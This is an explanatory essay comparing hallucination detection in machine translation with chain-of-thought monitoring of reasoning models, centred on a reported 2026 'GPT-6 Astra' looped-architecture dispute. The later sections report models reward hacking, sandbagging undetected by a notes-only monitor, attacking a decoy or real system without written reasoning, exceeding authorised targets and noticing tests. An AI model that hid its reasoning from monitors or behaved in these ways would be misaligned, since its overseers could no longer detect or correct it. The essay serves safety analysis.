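General language models can make the same comparison and mark the errors they find. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), the best setup merged three models' findings on 600 English-Russian translations. It found 82% of the errors that two professional linguists had marked as major, and 71% of the major errors it reported matched theirs. A third linguist, measured the same way, found 65%. This is strong evidence that software can match an expert at finding serious errors in that language pair, at about a twentieth of the cost.

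Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) are more pessimistic in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They measured how well annotators agreed on errors in long English-German and Chinese-English texts, where 1 is perfect agreement. For omissions, agreement between two people was 0.36. Agreement with the people was 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 0.06 and 0.15 for three other models. The two papers tested different models, languages and text lengths, so they do not directly contradict each other. But omissions include the lost *not*, and a model that scores well on major errors in general could still be weak on omissions.

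The instructions given to an auditing model also affect which errors it reports. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) found that GPT-4o reported no omissions until the prompt included an example of one. Before that change, it marked 3.29 errors per Chinese-English segment, while people marked 1.59. Many of the extra errors were real but minor, and a reviewer looking for dangerous mistakes would still have to read through them.

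### Measuring the source's contribution inside the network

The third approach uses the translation network's own computation. The simplest internal measure is the average log-probability that the network gave to the tokens in its output. A low value indicates uncertainty, but the network can give a high probability to a common English sentence that has little to do with the source.

Dale and colleagues therefore measured how much each output word depends on the source, with a method called ALTI+. It treats the result of each transformer layer as a sum of parts, each coming from one input token, and estimates each part's share of the total. Following these shares through all the layers gives the contribution of every source word and every earlier output word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the source is the German *Tolle Aussicht* ("great view") and a network produces either a correct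 translation or a hallucination:

| Output word | From *Tolle* | From *Aussicht* | From the output so far | Source total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| view | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Friendly | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| staff | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The score for a translation is the average of its source totals, which is 0.65 for "Great view" and 0.20 for "Friendly staff".

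Dale and colleagues compared this score with other methods on 3,415 German-English translations that an earlier team had picked as suspicious from 1.8 million. Professional annotators had found 323 hallucinations among the 3,415. The first and third columns of figures below give the AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100. The others give the share of alarms that are real when the detector is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

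| Method | All hallucinations: AUROC | Real alarms | Fully detached only: AUROC | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own probability (internal) | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (internal) | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE similarity (external) | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| XNLI implication (external) | 90.9 | 24.1% | 98.7 | 60.4% |
| COMET-QE, a general quality score (external) | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |

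The internal measure did about as well as the best external ones at detecting translations with no link to the source, but comparing the texts worked better for all hallucinations together. To catch 90% of them, an auditor using source contribution would have to flag about two thirds of the collection, and one using LaBSE about a third. Much of the difference arises because source contribution is averaged over the sentence, so a few invented words barely change the score of a mostly faithful translation. The 104 copies of one sentence also inflate the score of any detector that handles that sentence well.

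### When the ranking changes

HalOmi repeated the comparison with Meta's NLLB-200 model on 18 translation directions, including some with languages that have little training text, such as Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. For hallucinations, the best method ranked about 89% of pairs correctly in directions with plenty of data and 79% in the others. Most external methods did much worse where data was scarce, and XNLI fell close to chance. Of the older methods, the network's own probability was the most stable across directions. But the best detector overall was BLASER-QE, an external quality score built on sentence vectors for many languages. It equalled the best of the other methods where data was plentiful and beat them where it was scarce.

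Access to internal states therefore helps most where the auditor has no good external model for the language. *OTTAWA* (2024) reports that the HalOmi collection has 2,865 translations, with 145 to 197 per language pair. In some directions only about 3% contain a hallucination, so the scores there are based on about five such examples.

Internal detectors can also fail when the data changes. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, built one from token contributions, and it beat strong quality classifiers on English-Chinese and German-English. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes another, which flags unusual attention patterns. It did well in its original tests, including on Nepali-English, but was close to chance at finding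 hallucinations in HalOmi. This fits the earlier evidence that attention weights are an unreliable guide to which source words a network uses.

Researchers have found the same problem in language models that answer questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors using a model's internal states, when tuned on one set of questions, did no better than guessing on another. More complex detectors had no clear advantage over simple linear probes.

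A separate model's hidden states may even be more useful for finding hallucinations than those of the model that wrote the text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) had a small outside model read text that a larger model had written. One type of detector scored 0.242 at locating hallucinations when it used the outside model's hidden states, and at most 0.221 when it used the larger model's own. Simpler detectors did slightly better with the larger model's own states, and the researchers do not claim that their result holds generally. An auditor can download an open model and try this without asking the vendor for anything.

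### Small additions and missing words

None of these methods is reliable for the errors that are hardest to notice. In one HalOmi example, the Spanish translates "Speaker of the House" but adds "of Representatives", which the annotators marked as a hallucination. The translation's source contribution was 0.64, the same as that of a correct translation in the set. By contrast, a Spanish sentence about a social security bill, which NLLB-200 produced from little more than a date and a time, scored 0.23.

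The extra words about the House are arguably an improvement, because a Spanish reader may not know which house the English means. Vasileva and Sim also found useful additions at Language Weaver. Their aligner links each Italian word to the English words it translates and raises an alarm when two or more neighbouring words have no partner. On the 197 commented segments, it raised 76 alarms and caught 17 of the 22 additions. The other 59 were false, mostly because the aligner had made a mistake or Italian needs more words to say the same thing. In three cases the model had added a useful explanation, as a good human translator might. On newer output, the aligner also flagged a translation that spelled out "NSW" as "New South Wales". Their other detector, a quality score, raised no false alarms but found only 18% of the additions.

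To detect omissions, an auditor can reverse the calculation and measure how much the network used each source word. This was the best method for the task in HalOmi, though omissions were generally harder to detect than hallucinations. The average score fell to 0.29 when NLLB-200 left out the second of two sentences about a pharaoh's tomb. But when it dropped only "in a way" from another text, the score was 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.56 for a correct translation.

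Scoring each word separately avoids the averaging. Dale and colleagues found that contributions worked better than probabilities at the word level, and that combining the two worked better still. This is the strongest evidence from translation for internal access, because the scores could direct a reviewer to the *not* in "Do not take with alcohol". But if the network used the *not* and still expressed it wrongly, the score for that word would look normal.

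### An audit of 100,000 translations

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a hospital group has 100,000 translated sentences, 100 of which contain hallucinations. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 80 real alarms and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones, or 2,078 in total. A reviewer who spends a minute on each alarm needs about 35 hours to find the 80 hallucinations, and the other 20 remain unflagged.

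The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows assume that a second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Assumption | Alarms | Real | Share real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,078 | 80 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.1% of good translations flagged instead of 2% | 180 | 80 | 44% | 20 |
| 10,000 hallucinations instead of 100 | 9,800 | 8,000 | 82% | 2,000 |
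| Two detectors, both must flag | 104 | 64 | 62% | 36 |
| Two detectors, either may flag | 4,052 | 96 | 2% | 4 |

The rate in the third row is close to the average that Guerreiro and colleagues found for M2M models in languages with little training text. The same detector would be quite useful for those languages, even though it gives reviewers a great many false alarms in a language like Spanish.

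The fourth row shows the possible benefit of internal access. If a vendor could combine a comparison of the texts with a measure from inside the network, and the two failed on different sentences, the reviewer would have 95% less work. Real detectors are less independent, since a short or unusual sentence tends to cause errors in several at once. In one HalOmi example, the correct Spanish translation of the slang "Jeez" set off alarms for both hallucination and omission. In the Sinhala experiment, the best combination gave no weight to the translation network's own probability.

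That experiment also shows how easily one can mistake false alarms for findings. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran their detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 per system. In testing, it had wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct translations. At that rate, it would flag about 67 translations even if all 1,485 were correct, so all 51 alarms for the system with the fewest could be false. No human checked the flagged translations, and Obeysekara and Jayatilleke treat the counts as relative risk rather than error rates.

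Checking a random sample of the unflagged sentences would give the hospital some idea of what the detector misses, but finding rare errors takes a very large sample. With 20 hallucinations among 97,922 unflagged sentences, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about four times out of five. Finding none in 1,000 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or nearly 300 missed hallucinations.

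### Who can check what

A patient who reads only the translation can notice little beyond obvious errors, such as a mention of an anti-tank missile in medical instructions. A bilingual nurse can compare the translation with the source text, and a hospital can use LaBSE or a language model to do the same. Measuring how much the source text contributed to the translation requires the translation network's weights. The vendor has these, as does anyone who uses an open model such as NLLB-200, but a customer who buys translations usually receives only text.

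Even a vendor's own staff may not have access to a model's internal values. At Language Weaver, the quality team does not have the attention weights when it evaluates a translation, so Vasileva and Sim used an aligner instead. Customers can run some checks themselves, such as asking a language model for the same translation several times. If the answers differ in substance, at least one is probably wrong, but answers that agree could still share an error, especially one that comes from the training data.

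The main United States rule on machine translation in health care relies on people who compare texts. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a patient with limited English.
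- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The regulation took effect in July 2024. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down its provisions on gender identity but left the translation requirement in place.

Discharge instructions clearly fall under this rule, and a hospital can comply without access to hidden states. A translator who sees both texts should catch the missile error and has a fair chance of catching a missing *not*. But human reviewers can miss errors too. The linguist in the study by Popov et al. missed about a third of the errors that colleagues considered major, though partly because linguists disagree about what counts as an error.

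### From a wrong output to its cause

A wrong translation seldom shows what went wrong inside the network. The word "missile" in the Armenian translation could have come from a bad sentence pair in the training data, from the way the system split a rare drug name into pieces, or from a decoder that made too little use of the source, and each would produce the same text. The mistranslated Facebook caption doesn't show its cause either.

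Errors that look alike to a person can differ inside the network. Dale and colleagues found two groups among the German-English translations that annotators had labelled as strongly but not fully detached. The source contributions resembled those of complete hallucinations in one group and those of ordinary errors in the other. A record of reported errors would not have separated the groups, because both had the same label.

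Sometimes an error is easier to trace through the training data than through the network. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues found contained toxic language, and several models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated sources. The researchers found exact matches for these sentences in the web text behind the training data. This explains where the sentences came from, but not why a particular source sentence triggered one. To find that out, an investigator would need the exact model version and the original input, and would have to change the model's internal states and check whether the error disappears.

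## Reasoning models: the same choice between performance and readability

A hospital can compare translated discharge instructions with the original, but when an AI model plans a change to a company's software, there is no source text to compare the plan with. However, current reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Like the Esperanto in DLT, it is text that people can read and that later steps of the computation use.

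### Why written reasoning helps oversight

In a transformer, information travels only upward through the layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. Suppose a calculation takes ten consecutive steps and each layer can do one. A model with four layers has to write down an intermediate result after step 4 and another after step 8. A model with ten layers could finish without writing down any intermediate results.

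Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks. Their position paper, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adds that people can normally understand the chain of thought because models learned to write from human text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but overseers can rely less on this tendency than on the need for working memory.

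Training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and does not grade the notes it writes before answering. The notes can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, some models that exploited flaws in a test first wrote "Let's hack". A monitor, usually a second language model, can read the notes and flag such passages so the developer can block the action.

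*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of this. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Coverage is harder to judge, because the incriminating part of the reasoning may have stayed in the hidden states. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues also list four developments that could make the notes less useful:

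- Heavier training on final answers alone may let the notes drift away from ordinary English.
- Developers may start grading the notes, for instance for brevity or politeness, which teaches the model to write what scores well.
- Rewards for pleasant answers may change the notes too, since the same weights produce both.
- New architectures may pass hidden states from one step to the next, so that the model no longer needs to write.

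Researchers call this last possibility latent reasoning, or neuralese.

### Passing hidden states instead of words

A language model normally turns its last hidden state into one token and feeds that token back in. A choice among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens carries at most 16 bits of information, while the hidden state has 768 numbers even in the smallest GPT-2. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that skips the token and feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times before the model returns to writing tokens.

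They first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. In each later stage, they replaced another written step with hidden states and computed the training penalty only on the remaining text. As in translation, this penalty does not favour readable states.

They tested the method on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every yumpus is a rempus").

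| Method | Mathematics: correct | Tokens or hidden steps | ProsQA: correct | Tokens or hidden steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Same stages, blank filler tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
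| Coconut without the stages of written reasoning | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Coconut scored far higher than written reasoning on ProsQA, but most of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps during training, since a model trained in the same stages without hidden states reached 95.5%. On the mathematics problems, the hidden states raised accuracy by 10 to 12.5 points over the variants without them, although written reasoning still scored about 9 points higher than Coconut. The last row shows that Coconut needed written solutions to learn from, because without them it did no better than a model that answered immediately.

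Hao and colleagues could partly read the states. When they passed the first state in a mathematics problem through the output layer, as the logit lens does, they often found an intermediate result of the calculation. In one puzzle, they made the model continue in words after its hidden steps. After one step, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After two steps, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different path, so it had apparently kept several paths open, whereas a written step would have named just one.

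*Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on this method, points out that feeding back a hidden state is worthwhile only if the state holds information that a token would lose. Decoding the state into tokens therefore loses the information that makes the method useful. The essay also argues that the earlier work on translating messages between game-playing networks probably would not help, because that work identifies a vector by the situation in which a network sends it. Two models asked to write secure code are in the same situation even if one intends to deceive the user, so the vectors for both intentions would get the same translation.

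Each hidden step also adds to the computation between readable tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so with six hidden steps, a mathematics problem goes through (6 + 1) × 12 = 84 layers before the next readable token.

A later method, CODI, trains the hidden states to resemble those of a model that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied both methods on models with up to four billion parameters, far fewer than commercial reasoning models have.

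### Reasoning in sentence vectors

Meta's Large Concept Model reasons one sentence at a time. According to *The Future of AI* (2025), an encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the core of the model uses these vectors to predict the next one, and a decoder turns the result into text or speech.

The vectors come from SONAR (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), which was built from a version of Meta's NLLB translation model. SONAR averages the encoder's output into one vector per sentence and gives the decoder only that vector. This brought back the single-vector bottleneck that attention had removed from translation in 2014. Across 200 languages, the change lowered scores by 2.5 BLEU points for translation into English and 3.3 points for translation out of English.

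SONAR's decoder can write any of the 200 languages, so a developer could decode every intermediate vector of a Large Concept Model into a language the auditor reads. This is a clear advantage over Coconut. How far the auditor could trust the decoded text depends on what the vectors preserve.

Duquenne and colleagues measured this in several ways. They decoded vectors back into the original language and scored the results with BLEU. They also checked whether a foreign sentence's vector was closest to that of its correct English translation. In a harder version, they added decoys made by changing a name, number or causal claim in the English sentences.

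| What the training rewarded | Translation into English (BLEU) | Copying (BLEU) | Wrong match | Wrong match with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 33.2 | 28.6 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation and exact copying | 17.6 | 94.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| SONAR's final mixture | 32.7 | 41.7 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

Rewarding exact copies made the vectors reproduce their own sentences almost perfectly, but translations of the same sentence moved apart and translation into English collapsed. The final mixture keeps the languages together but makes the copies less exact. In one decoded sentence, "chair" became "chairman", "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages". These changes are harmless, but when the test included decoys, the closest vector was the wrong one 15.2% of the time. A decoded step of reasoning could therefore contain a wrong number.

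Duquenne and colleagues also warn that the decoder may restore information from what it learned about language rather than from the vector. An auditor reading a fluent sentence would not know which parts came from the vector. Decoding the same vector into five languages would be a weak check, because the same decoder produces all five sentences.

The vectors that the core predicts may be harder to read than those of real sentences. The decoder was trained on encoded sentences, but the core can produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and the decoder will still turn it into text. The core may also use differences between vectors that don't affect the decoder's output. A developer could largely prevent this by decoding each vector, encoding the text again and having the core continue only from the new vector. The reasoning would then pass through words, as in pivot translation,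 and the model would lose whatever the words left out.

The shared space also works better for some languages than others. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) compares a new version of the space with the original on matching sentences to their English translations. The error rate fell from 5.1% to 1.2% for Afrikaans and from 49.5% to 27.6% for Nigerian Fulfulde, while for one variety of Arabic it rose from 8.3% to 10.9%. The original's error rates are higher in this comparison than in the 2023 paper, so the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

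Other successors report modest gains. *SONAR-LLM* (2025), which mainly aims to handle long texts efficiently, predicts sentence vectors but learns from the words they decode into. The experiments cover only English, and the paper claims no fundamentally new capabilities. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), a small model also learns to predict "concepts" from a fixed vocabulary. These concepts are vectors too, so people cannot read them. The model averaged 39.8% accuracy on nine tests, compared with 38.4% for a baseline.

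### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, using recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development". A looped model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, which gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

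The blog Astral Codex Ten works through a small example. A model has four layers, and the hidden state passes through layers 2 and 3 three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

That makes 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8 steps from input to output. Unlike Coconut, the model still writes a token at the end of each pass. For an overseer, it is like an ordinary model with eight layers. On the ten-step calculation described earlier, it would write down one intermediate result, after step 8. The same four layers without the loop would write down two.

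Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Astral Codex Ten takes him to mean that Astra only continues a long trend. Developers had been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody had called that a threat to oversight. The blog's figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra are guesses.

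This is a good answer to the fear that any loop produces neuralese, but a factor of two still matters. A plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing needs at least nine written notes in a model with 100 layers, but only four in a model with 200. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, so his figure doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer could in principle let a model keep looping until it solves the problem, without it ever writing anything. Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody can yet train such a model, because models learn to reason from text that people wrote, and no comparable record of hidden-state reasoning exists. Coconut's failure when trained without written solutions supports this.

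Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes two more critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators had worked out what happened partly by reading the models' chains of thought.

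Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies could copy the technique and extend it until no readable reasoning remained. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* reports a similar warning from Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides wrote the 2025 paper together. Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic, were all co-authors. The 2025 paper suggests that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought and, if they release the model, document the decision in its system card.

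The claims in this dispute have very different backing:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source. Pachocki did not deny it, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki. OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar methods | RBC-Ukraine, in an article based on *The Information* |
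| Astra is harder to monitor than Sol | OpenAI, with test results |

### What OpenAI measured

On the day of *The Information*'s report, OpenAI promised to deploy the new model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes. Two days later, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details.

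Most of the decline comes from shorter notes, which are sometimes empty or nearly so. When the two models wrote equally long notes, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in some tests. For example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to a set of health questions, but the reasons in its notes looked independent of that opinion. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found Astra's notes more compressed than Sol's but generally understandable. So the problem is more that the notes leave things out than that they are hard to read.

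Astra can also work out much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI gave it mathematics problems to solve in a single pass and estimated its time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. The horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon had doubled roughly every year, so Astra's lead over Sol amounts to about three years of growth at that rate. UK AISI cautions that its estimate may be too high if similar problems were in the training data.

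*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the time horizon is most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did especially well on tasks that need many steps in sequence, and *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* also found it much better than Sol at multi-step questions. Extra depth would produce this pattern, but better training could too. Either way, Pachocki's factor of two is a poor guide to how much Astra can work out without readable reasoning.

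OpenAI also tested how well the models can control their notes, for instance by writing them only in lowercase letters when told to. When the notes were about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can shape its notes on request might also be able to hide something in them. When OpenAI told the models to fail test questions on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the notes caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors on one set of questions, but nearly all of Sol's.

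In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When OpenAI also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning and carried out some successful attacks without writing any. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

Astra could not hide long reasoning, however. In one experiment, it had to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while doing a programming task. Each problem needed at least 1,000 tokens of output, and a monitor that could see the notes and actions always noticed. Tasks this difficult still required written reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues had argued.

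OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its notes. This does not directly address whether such changes helped Astra solve problems without notes, and OpenAI found that the two abilities increased together.

OpenAI says that the most worrying results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra behaves better overall. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that in 41% to 51% of samples at high reasoning settings, Astra wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore does not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way.

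*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the system card, predicts that within a year OpenAI will very probably no longer be able to rely on this kind of monitoring as it does now. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

### Translation and reasoning compared

The people in this dispute were arguing about reasoning models, so any lesson from translation is an inference. The two cases differ on four points:

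| | Machine translation | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable record that developers could lose | Phrase tables, alignments, pivot text | Chain of thought |
| Computation between readable tokens | A few dozen layers | One pass through the network today, or the whole task if hidden states replace the notes |
| Check against a source | Anyone who reads both languages can do it | Only some tasks have a result that people can test |
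| Goals over time | None beyond the current text | Agents work toward a result over many steps |

Phrase tables and chains of thought are both readable records, but they have different uses. Engineers could correct a phrase-based translation system by editing its tables. A chain of thought is a less complete record, and deleting a sentence from it may change nothing if the model computed the answer in its hidden states. But OpenAI uses chains of thought to find out whether a model is misbehaving on purpose, a purpose nobody needed phrase tables for.

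The lack of a source text matters most when a model deliberately underperforms. Someone who compares a bad translation with its source can see that it is bad, even without knowing the cause. If a model gives a poor answer in a safety test, an overseer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model was unable to do better or chose not to.

A translation network also computes the same thing whether or not anyone examines its hidden states. But Astra wrote less when it was told about a monitor, so monitoring can change what there is to read.

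### How far the precedent reassures

The best argument for optimism is that machine translation improved without readable intermediate steps, and people can still catch serious errors by comparing the source and the translation. Software that compared the two texts was also better at detecting hallucinations overall than measurements inside the network. Monitors could check an agent's actions in a similar way. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can recognise many highly destructive acts from the actions alone, and Astra's actions were somewhat more revealing than Sol's.

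After translation switched to neural networks, tools for reading hidden states also improved, from probes to the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic uses on Claude. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a similar approach for future models that no longer reason in readable text, namely training another model to translate their reasoning. There may be time to develop this, because the published designs that reason in hidden states or sentence vectors have so far improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it, and Astra still has to write down long reasoning.

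The best argument against relying on the precedent is that the safeguards in translation depend on the source text, and nobody has an equivalent reference for checking a model's plans. Christiano used Klingon to illustrate this problem. A model that pursues a goal may also have a reason to avoid detection, whereas translation errors do not adapt to the detector.

The switch to neural translation is also a warning, because developers lost readability as a side effect and major services had changed over within about three years of the first competitive results. Recurrent depth has a similar commercial appeal, which is why the critics worry about the example Astra sets. AI developers would lose a safeguard they use now, rather than just a convenient way to find and fix errors, as translation engineers did. OpenAI expects that if future models show similar declines, it will soon be much less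 confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.
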